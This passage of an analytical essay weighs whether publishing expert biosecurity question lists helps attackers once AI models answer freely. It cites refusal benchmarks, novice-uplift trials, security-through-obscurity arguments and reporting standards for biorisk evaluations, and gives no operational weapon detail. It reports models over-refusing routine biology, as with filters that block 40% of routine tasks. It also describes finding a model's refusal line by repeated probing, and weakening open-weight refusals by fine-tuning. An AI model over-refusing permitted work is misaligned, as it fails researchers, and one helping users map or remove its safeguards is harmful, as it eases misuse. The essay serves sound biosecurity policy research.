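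$$\Delta P = (q_1 - q_0)\cdot a \cdot c$$

The table shows the result for three situations. It leaves out *c*, which is the same in all of them. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | *q* without the list | *q* with the list | *a* | *q* × *a* without the list | *q* × *a* with the list | Added by the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers are rare | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
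| Models answer freely | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Models answer freely and also suggest the questions | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.57 | just under 0.05 |

If people manage to carry out good advice one time in ten, the list adds 0.002 when answers are rare, 0.038 when models answer freely, and about 0.005 when models both answer freely and suggest the questions.

In this example, the list is 19 times as valuable to an attacker when models answer freely. Models that suggest questions cancel most of that increase, but the list still adds more than twice as much as it did when answers were rare. It would be worth less than it was then only if the models raised *q* to about 0.58 by themselves.

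The last row also assumes that the list can't raise *q* above 0.60, however much the models have helped. That is reasonable if models produce the same questions as experts, but the list adds more if their questions differ. The list raises *q* from 0.20 to 0.60 by reaching half of the people who would otherwise have missed the question. If it also reached half of those who still missed the question after using the models, *q* would rise from 0.55 to 0.775, and the list would add 0.21.

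The same effects apply to the time a project takes. In the 1,000-step example, the list saved less than 9% of the work when each bottleneck took 500 hours to overcome, and about 80% when each took 10. Models that answer freely could move the time per bottleneck from 500 hours toward 10, at least for bottlenecks that are mostly about information. But if models also cut the time for each check from an hour to six minutes, the list saves only about 32% of the work, even with 10-hour bottlenecks.

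### How many of the questions models answer

The best evidence on how freely models answer comes from BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, without jailbreaks, tools or follow-up questions. They counted a prompt as refused if the model declined it in at least seven of the ten runs.

The least cautious model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users. Adding a second model brought the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. The other 46 models added nothing. Someone looking for answers therefore gains very little by trying many models, because a single permissive one answers nearly all the prompts. For six of the ten remaining prompts, at least one model gave an answer in at least one of its ten attempts.

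These figures measure only whether a model gave an answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful, and Marshall and colleagues call them an "upper bound on information access". With 95% coverage, *a* is therefore at most 0.95. If half of the answers were wrong, *a* would be 0.475, and the list would add 0.19 instead of 0.38.

Some models did refuse consistently, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which declined 96.4% of the time. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models in July 2026, the four together answered about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three had all refused. However, refusal rates can change within weeks. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports mostly flat scores over a more recent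 period, from 6 October to 5 November. Even so, an author who publishes a list because today's models refuse the questions is relying on settings that a company can change at any time.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are less strict than the best closed models. The most cautious open-weight model in the BioTIER test, GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1% of the time, and users can weaken its refusals further with some fine-tuning. Those closed models' strict refusals would matter more if open-weight models were equally strict or much less capable.

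In July 2026, SecureBio estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had estimated the gap at six to twelve months. SecureBio concluded that strict refusals by other models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

A small, informal comparison suggests that the gap between open-weight and closed models can be negligible on an ordinary research question. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a harmless question about processing clinical samples, and an expert colleague graded their reports. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's report took about three and a half minutes and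 cost five cents. The open-weight models were clearly usable, though one question and one grader can't establish a ranking.

The lag is short compared with how long a published list stays available. Anyone who posts a list today should assume that its readers will soon have a model as good as today's best closed ones, with weaker refusals or none. On that assumption, readers can get answers, and the list's danger depends on how good those answers are.

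### How good the answers are for a beginner

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study of computer-based biology tasks described earlier, gave participants the questions, so in effect it set *q* close to 1 and measured *a*. The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

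The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got most of the questions wrong. If *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.17, the list in the table adds 0.068 instead of 0.02. That is a little over three times as much, far less than 19 times.

This probably understates how much models can help a reader now. The study used models from 2025, which often scored better alone than the novices did with their help. Some participants would therefore have done better by copying the model's answer. A reader with a good list could do the same for each question, but would have no way to tell which answers were wrong.

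### What happened in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested in one experiment whether novices could work out what to ask, get good answers and carry them out. They gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and told them what to achieve, but gave them no protocols or list of the right materials. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from three companies with the safety classifiers switched off.

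Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On the most promising task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have modestly reduced the chance of success or well over doubled it.

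People with models did get further. A larger share of them than of people without models reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the DNA assembly task, people with models also requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Models seem to have helped them work out where to start, which is part of knowing what to ask, but then often gave them bad advice.

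A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports this reading. It draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable way to join them, then do the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of fragments and a joining method that could have worked.

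These numbers give rough values for two of the three chances on this step. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan, so *a* was about 0.48. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so *c* was about 0.41, roughly double what the original count implied. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice and had been as skilled in the lab as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

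Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. In 2025, an expert's question would have helped a novice both by showing what to ask and by wording it in a way that got a better answer. Wording matters less with newer models, so the second benefit of a list is shrinking.

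### Trials that are still missing

Earlier trials found even less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which plans made with and without AI were about equally viable. Those models are several generations old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

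There also seems to be no laboratory trial of people with some training, the readers a list would probably help most. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the eight-week trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped, but that analysis covered only the cell-growing task, and almost all the participants were close to beginners. A list could help novices ask more precise questions, but it wouldn't help them judge the answers.

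None of these studies compared people who had an expert list with people who didn't. A direct test would need four groups: one with a list and a model, one with only a list, one with only a model, and one with neither. If free answers make lists more dangerous, the list should improve results more for people with a model than for people without one. Researchers could run this test on a harmless subject such as cheesemaking. Until they do, the main support for the claim that models multiply the value of a list is the arithmetic.

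### Can a model write the list itself?

If a model can produce the same questions as the experts, a published list adds little. There is some evidence that models can write questions of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models' knowledge of biology with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer unaided but non-experts would find hard without the abstract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and current models are much stronger.

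Someone who doesn't know what to pursue can also get suggestions from a model. Chan and colleagues mention a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots identified candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. This was one of the first demonstrations to raise concern about AI and biological weapons.

But writing good questions about a paper is easier than knowing which papers matter. The abstracts came from the WMDP forget set, which means much of the selection happened before the model started. The questions were also about published findings. The exercise doesn't show that a model can pick the 20 bottlenecks out of 1,000 steps or put the steps of a whole project in order.

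A model's suggested questions are also harder to trust than an expert's. Suppose a beginner asks a model why a cheese might fail and gets 40 plausible questions about milk, salt, temperature and humidity. An experienced cheesemaker might have asked only three. The right three are probably among the 40, but the beginner still has to work out which they are. A model that answers freely makes this easier, since asking all 40 takes almost no effort, but the beginner then has 40 answers of uneven quality to sort through.

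A model's questions probably overlap most with the experts' on lists that draw on published literature, and least on lists that record practical experience, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. But a model that outscores virologists on that test must contain much of the relevant knowledge, and may be able to identify the same problems if someone asks what tends to go wrong. How often and how well models do this unprompted matters more to the value of a list than how often they refuse.

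### Does carrying it out stay just as hard?

The table held *c* fixed, but AI and other technology may raise it. The effect of a list would rise in proportion.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people overestimate how hard basic laboratory work is. They distinguish manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only foundational skills. The eight-week trial suggests that even foundational work is harder than this implies, since about 19 in 20 participants in both groups failed to finish the core tasks. However, some of those failures came from bad advice, and eight weeks is a short time for a determined person.

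Robots can also replace some of the manual work. In one part of *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and all three attempts succeeded. The researchers ran each script, showed the model any error messages and let it fix them. The experiment required a robot, the right materials and people who knew how to set it up, so the result is most relevant to attackers who already have access to a good laboratory.

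Forecasters don't seem to expect the danger to rise in proportion to laboratory success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. They associated a hypothetical fivefold improvement in the laboratory with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that much of the risk comes from other sources, or that other obstacles would remain. The three-factor formula leaves those obstacles out because it covers only one of a project's many steps.

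### Which way the marginal risk moves

The marginal risk of a list that records experts' practical experience has probably risen since models began answering freely. There is fairly strong evidence that models answer such questions, but weak evidence that they can select them as well as experts do. The increase is probably well below the factor of 19 in the illustration, because many answers are still wrong. It should be largest for readers with enough training to notice when an answer doesn't make sense.

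The marginal risk from a list drawn from published papers is small and probably falling, because a reader can have a model write a similar one. In bench biology, a low *c* keeps the increase in risk small in absolute terms for any kind of list. The increase would be larger for cyberattacks and other work done entirely on a computer, where a good answer may be most of what an attacker needs.

The marginal risk of a list and the overall danger can also move in opposite directions. When models both suggest the questions and answer them, an attacker without the list reaches 0.52 in the table, compared with 0.01 when good answers were rare. The list adds less than 0.05. If models become that capable, withholding lists will prevent little of the harm, and most of the protection will have to come from model safeguards and controls on materials and equipment.

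## Is withholding the questions security through obscurity?

If protection against misuse has to come mostly from safeguards and physical controls, hiding a list of questions may look like a poor substitute. Computer security experts use the term "security through obscurity" to criticize protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. Applied to question lists, the criticism is that attackers will get the questions anyway, so secrecy creates a false sense of safety and shuts out researchers who could help fix the weaknesses the questions expose.

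### Kerckhoffs's principle

The objection goes back to 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if an enemy steals it. Only the key, the setting that scrambles a particular message, has to stay secret.

The reason is that thousands of soldiers may use the same cipher, so its design will leak sooner or later. Replacing the design could take years, while replacing a key takes minutes. Door locks work the same way. A burglar can buy the same model and take it apart, but the owner needs a new key only if the old one goes missing.

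Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system can therefore have some secrets, but it shouldn't depend on ones that are hard to keep and hard to replace. A list of bottlenecks is impossible to replace, which is a good reason not to depend on its secrecy but not a reason to publish it. If a cipher is safe only while its design stays secret, an engineer can build a better one, but nobody can redesign biology so that knowing the hard steps doesn't help an attacker.

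In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accuse AI companies that hide how their systems work of security through obscurity. They concede that the idea behind obscurity is "in a technical sense correct", because hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to using obscurity as the main protection instead of one measure among many. They also argue that secrecy makes systems worse over time because fewer people find the flaws.

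If a leak of the list would force someone to start screening DNA orders, they are relying on obscurity and should be screening already. Wintermute and colleagues describe model refusals as one of several layers of defence, along with DNA screening, oversight of laboratories and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. Keeping the list secret can add to these layers, but it can't replace any of them.

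Lewis and colleagues explicitly defend obscurity, writing that it "may be unreliable, but its opposite may be even worse". They count it among the options between full publication and full secrecy. Their examples include not drawing attention to a possible misuse and writing in jargon that only professionals understand. They warn that such measures may stop working as science becomes more accessible. Jargon is now a weak barrier, because an AI model will explain it to anyone who asks.

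### When does disclosure help defenders?

The wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" contradicts "no security through obscurity". The law professor Peter Swire, a former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The combinations give four cases, shown here with examples from the museum.

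| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the opening hours | Open source: the design of a lock that hundreds of museums use |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: where the guards will stand tonight | Information sharing: a warning about a new way to forge courier papers |

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that the model ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers. People can use it to work out what to ask about a list, but they can still disagree about where the list belongs in the model.

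Whether attackers can find the information anyway depends partly on how easily they can try. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will hear about it and walk around it. Computer systems are especially vulnerable to this because attackers can probe them repeatedly with little effort and share what they learn.

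Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a secret. The chance that the secret survives *n* attempts is:

$$S(n) = (1 - 0.001)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uncovering a secret, the chance that it stays hidden is about 99% after 10 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Someone probing a website can easily make 10,000 attempts, but someone looking for the bottlenecks in a biological weapon by trial and error may need weeks and new materials for each attempt. Secrecy should therefore last longer for practical knowledge gained only at the bench. It offers little protection for questions drawn from published papers, because attackers can search the literature as easily as they can probe a website.

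Disclosure also helps more when outsiders can help fix what they see. A stranger who finds a software flaw can report it, the manufacturer can fix it, and users can install the fix. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

A developer can fix a model that gives a dangerous answer to a prompt, though not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But if a question reveals an unexpectedly easy route to a weapon, there is no manufacturer to fix the problem, and developing a vaccine or tightening controls on a material can take years. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by the AI researcher Sam Marks that AI may be more like biosecurity than computer security, mainly because weaknesses in AI, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix.

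Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and no way to reach them without also telling attackers. The leading AI companies are few and easy to contact privately, so for them a list of expert questions mostly fits the information-sharing case. Small developers of open-weight models are more numerous and harder to vet, so the argument for publication is stronger for them.

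Finally, some secrets can be replaced after a leak. Swire's landowner can fill in the old pits and dig new ones, so each trespasser is in effect the first. Museums can change the guard rota, and computer users their passwords. But a step in growing a bacterium that is difficult this year will probably be difficult next year, so a leaked list that identifies it will stay useful.

This makes sharing an irreplaceable list risky even among trustworthy people. If 5 organisations hold a copy and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 40 organisations it is about 55%. The percentages are invented, but the risk does rise with the number of organisations holding a copy, so authors who plan to share a list widely should assume that it will eventually become public.

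### The hazard, the refusal line and the test

Authors who withhold questions may be trying to protect the hazardous information itself, the exact point where a model starts to refuse, or the validity of a test. The charge of security through obscurity best fits withholding questions to hide the refusal point.

| What secrecy protects | How easily can outsiders discover it? | Can its owner replace it after a leak? | Does publishing it help defenders? |
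|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information, such as a list of obscure bottlenecks | With difficulty, if it comes from practical experience | No | Somewhat, but few of them can act on it |
| The line at which a model refuses | Easily, by asking the model | Yes, but people can find the new line too | Yes, because they can point out mistakes |
| The validity of a test | With difficulty, unless someone leaks the questions | Yes, by writing new questions | Yes, but developers may train on the questions |

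The refusal line is hard to hide because users can find it by testing. If 1,000 versions of a request were arranged from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and a model refused everything beyond a certain point, a user could try the middle version, see whether the model refused, and discard half of the range. Repeating this would find the line in ten queries, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real models are less consistent, so the search would take more queries, and a company can suspend accounts that keep probing. But nobody can stop people from testing an open-weight model on their own computers.

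A safeguard that works only while attackers don't know which requests a model refuses will therefore not work for long. Publishing the limits also lets scientists find out what the model will help with and complain when it refuses legitimate work. The case for secrecy is better for requests that a company monitors but doesn't refuse. Swire compares surveillance to a hidden camera, which can stay hidden through many attacks because attackers don't discover it the way they discover the pit.

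Even people who dislike security through obscurity accept temporary secrecy about unfixed flaws. Under "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Leaving the weak theme in BioTIER unnamed fits this practice if the secrecy ends once developers have fixed the problem. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded may never be fixed, which would leave no obvious date for publishing.

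Test validity is a separate issue because the worry is contamination, not attackers. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful merely because its details are public.

School exams are a closer parallel. Examiners publish the syllabus and the marking scheme but keep the questions secret until exam day. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the design of the exam is the cipher and the questions are the key, so keeping the questions secret doesn't violate the principle. If they leak, the examiners can write new ones. At WMDP's cost of roughly $50 per question, replacing a 300-question test would cost about $15,000, although questions that require rare laboratory experience would probably cost much more.

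*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that keeping exact prompts private can both protect a test and reduce a hazard. But an author who cites only the hazard, when the real concern is the test's validity, needlessly invites the charge of security through obscurity.

### Evaluations that outsiders can't check

The most persuasive complaints about secrecy concern the evaluations that AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed eight companies' practices in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, June 2025). It found that, apart from publicly described benchmarks, most evaluations came with so little detail that readers could not tell what they measured. The reviewers largely had to take the companies' word for the results, even though companies have an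 incentive to test too lightly or report too little.

One of their examples is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set a threshold of five times that score. This comes to 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores. It also left out the grading rubric, which is easier to justify on grounds of hazard.

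Ho and Berg accept that some of the secrecy is probably valid. But they think information hazards are "unlikely to be the full story", because companies also leave out harmless details such as who tried to make the model misbehave and how hard they tried.

This criticism is strong against secrecy about methods but much weaker against secrecy about questions. Anthropic could have published the range of scores without revealing anything about weapons. Ho and Berg's own judgement of the benchmarks also shows that a test can be informative without public questions. They considered SecureBio's private Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP, whose questions are public but often resemble a science quiz. SecureBio had described its test well enough for outsiders to judge it.

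*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that model reports often omit basic methods, so outsiders can't interpret or repeat the tests. It proposes a reporting standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, to address this. For example, OpenAI changed a published laboratory benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions before testing o3. The change may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the scores with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

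McCaslin and colleagues also recall cases in which companies misled the public about safety, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which concealed data about the painkiller Vioxx. These cases are a fair reason not to trust companies to judge their own products, but they don't show that everyone needs to see the questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details create information or attention hazards, and they suggest an independent check for those.

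A more basic objection is that nobody has shown the hazard is large enough to justify secrecy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks, and found the research immature, often speculative and not very transparent. Two of the four studies it lists are the RAND and GPT-4 studies mentioned earlier. The third had about a dozen participants and no comparison with the internet, and the fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without giving the sample size. The same contractor was involved in three of the four.

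Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date for current models, because the models named in those studies were no newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3. Novices have since done much better with AI on computer-based biology tasks, although the later laboratory trial found no significant overall benefit. The criticism of the methods is less dated, and it also applies to question lists, because no study has measured how much a list helps an attacker.

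But weak evidence that a list is dangerous isn't evidence that it is safe, and publication is irreversible. Yet keeping a list secret until better studies exist can hinder those studies. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to examine the whole chain of steps between a harmful intention and an attack, and an ordered task list like the one in the Biothreat framework would be very useful for that. Authors who withhold such a list because its hazard is uncertain therefore have some obligation to let researchers use it to reduce that uncertainty.

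### Secrecy that spreads too far

Reviewing a report for hazardous information may also lead its authors to remove more than they need to. In an account published by the National Academies, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience describes the review of a report that Twist had drafted with Microsoft. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. He observed that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

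Suppose five reviewers each have a 90% chance of approving a harmless passage, and they keep it only if all five approve. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so they will remove about two in every five harmless passages.

The opposite problem arises when five teams have each written a similar hazardous list and any one of them can publish. If each team has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its list is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. Leaving the decision to each team therefore makes too much public, although a rule that requires unanimous approval keeps too much secret. Diggans suggests a shared vocabulary and a structured way to debate the hazards, which could reduce both kinds of error by making people give reasons.

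It is hard to give reasons for withholding information when the reasons may also be hazardous. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how calling "Info hazard!" can end a discussion of biological risks without an explanation. Newcomers then have to defer to people whose reasoning they can't examine. With question lists, an author can usually explain something safely. Saying "The list is in order, and we think the order would help an attacker" reveals much less than the order itself, and gives critics a claim to dispute.

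Secrecy can also serve private interests. Swire later distinguished security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A private prompt set can give a company or research group an advantage over its rivals, whether or not the prompts are hazardous. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum toxin H case that calls it unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. An author can answer a suspicion of self-interest by offering the list to qualified competitors on the same terms as to friends.

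The positive case for openness is that it recruits more people to solve a problem and puts pressure on those who neglect it. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews about managing information hazards in biosecurity, argues that dangerous ideas get rediscovered anyway, and that telling people in key disciplines gets more of them working on solutions. The expert distinguishes sharing in small circles from issuing a press release, so the argument supports generous access more than full publication.

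Publicising security weaknesses can pressure an industry to fix them. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) reports that a US government watchdog's published findings about weak defences at commercial nuclear plants were key to overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter security standards. A private warning might have been easier to ignore. AI companies might respond to similar pressure, but critics can apply it by publishing how often each model fails, as Marshall and colleagues did, without publishing the prompts.

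### Do developers build worse safeguards without the prompts?

Secrecy could cause more harm than it prevents if it leaves other developers with worse safeguards. This is plausible, since a small developer may not be able to pay experts, and an organisation with no record in AI safety may not qualify for access to the best prompt sets. The BioTIER results also show that open-weight models refuse less often than the most cautious closed ones.

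However, a model may have a low refusal rate for reasons other than a lack of prompts. Its developer may not want it to refuse, may fear annoying legitimate users, or may see little point in refusals that users can remove. The developer may also have good prompts but use them badly.

Some evidence suggests that missing prompts aren't the only obstacle to testing. Ho and Berg found that as of June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not released any information about whether they tested their models for biological risk. WMDP's questions and answers had been public for more than a year by then. The companies may have run tests without reporting them, and WMDP doesn't test refusal. Still, the availability of free questions had not been enough to get these four companies to publish results.

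Tests of models from the best-funded companies support the same conclusion. Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Combinations that refused more of the concealed hazards also tended to refuse more of the routine research, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Differences in general strictness could therefore account for about 83% (0.91 squared) of the variation in how many hazards each combination refused. A well-targeted safeguard would refuse many hazards and little routine work.

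Filters that react to alarming words are largely responsible. GPT-5.5's filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was dangerous instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. That is a small improvement from a small sample, but it came from letting the models reason about the biology, without any new training prompts.

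These four companies can afford to hire experts, so a lack of money for prompts is unlikely to explain their poor targeting. They may still have lacked the right kind of prompt, since the hazards in this test were hidden in data files. The result is weak evidence about small developers, who may lack both the money and the right kind of prompt.

Small models have similar faults. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tested five open-weight models with 75 prompts and found that none cleanly separated harmless from hazardous biology. Some refusals depended on superficial features such as formatting, and two models treated most harmless biology as dangerous. Large companies also developed these models, although the models' small size may explain some of the errors. DeLeeuw is an independent researcher, so the audit also shows that outsiders can find serious flaws without a large expert prompt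 set.

Besides finding flaws, outsiders have built good safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's proxy documents to make their filtered models resistant to tampering. Other researchers have used the public prompts in FORTRESS and Do-Not-Answer. Nobody can infer from these examples how much better the work would have been with more realistic questions.

The effect of withholding questions also depends on the type of question. Fixing a filter that blocks legitimate research because of alarming words requires more examples of harmless requests that contain such words. Researchers can publish many of these at little risk, especially when they come from published studies. Withholding expert prompts could be a real obstacle when a filter misses disguised hazards, because fixing that problem requires realistic dangerous requests.

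An experiment could measure how much withholding expert prompts weakens refusal training. Researchers could train two copies of the same open-weight model to refuse, one on public prompts only and the other on the same number of prompts, including some restricted expert ones. BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users. If its authors agreed, the researchers could use half to train the second copy and the other 199 to test both copies. Refusal rates of 60% and 70% would differ by about twice the standard error, which is just enough to suggest a real effect. The researchers would also have to check how often each copy refused harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the 199.

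## What can be published when the full list is withheld?

Authors who withhold a prompt set can still publish details such as its size, its headings, a sample question and the scores of the models they tested. They can release a safer substitute or let an independent reviewer inspect the original. These options differ in how much outsiders can check and how much an attacker could learn.

### Three audiences for the same test

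In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed dividing information about biological safety tests among three audiences. As a precaution, information would reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard.

| Audience | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main results and limitations, and one example question without hazardous details such as the name of a virus |
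| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other AI developers and known researchers | Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of the results |
| Those who need the information to make decisions, such as the model's developer, its evaluators and security agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and what help they would need from AI. A full one can look much like the ordered task list in the Biothreat framework, which is probably why the Forum would keep it from the public. For the most severe threats, the Forum would keep full threat models mostly private even within trusted networks.

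A private prompt set belongs with the most restricted material, a stricter rule than BioTIER's practice of sharing prompts with vetted organisations. However, a footnote says that evaluators may sometimes benefit from sharing their own datasets through trusted networks.

Other footnotes record a disagreement about "model enhancements", the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, such as giving it extra tools. Many experts wanted developers to publish these techniques, since a low score means little if the testers made little effort. But the same techniques could help someone misuse the model. The Forum found too little agreement to make them public, and suggested publishing only the hours spent or general principles. Further footnotes allow developers to be vague about the branch of biology or the people who took part, depending on the results.

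Some experts also told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to be able to review that claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Publishing less in that case is reasonable for the model's answers and weaknesses, which are more hazardous if the model is capable. It makes less sense for the questions, because an attacker would learn the same things from them whatever the model scored.

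The Forum advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but would allow a report to name one that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the open model in their pilot because it refused so rarely, while BioTIER named the least cautious model it tested. Naming the model seems better, because attackers can easily find out which open models rarely refuse, and other researchers can't repeat a test on a model they can't identify.

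### An example question or an independent witness

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is stricter about examples. A company's report on a new model must include at least one question and a sample answer from each chemical or biological test. The company may redact major parts if the rest still shows how complex the task is. To get full credit, it must also state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat. Otherwise a company could choose an unusually hard question to make an easy test look demanding.

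The example is one of 28 criteria, and most of the others reveal nothing about weapons. They include the number of questions, the answer format, the graders' qualifications and how often the graders agreed.

Details like these can be informative. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help with chemical and biological weapons. It runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Ho and Berg had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for leaving out the range of possible scores. The card also plots each expert's rating. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. This disagreement, which an average would have hidden, is a good reason not to rely heavily on the chemistry result.

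But the card mostly refers readers to earlier cards for information about its automated virology tests. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers may miss it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. Each report contained some useful details that the other two lacked. A company had judged each of those details safe to publish, so hazard is a weak excuse for the others to omit them, although the companies' tests were not identical.

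When a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a company omit it without losing credit. The company must state that it gave the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and the third party must provide a relevant statement, called an attestation.

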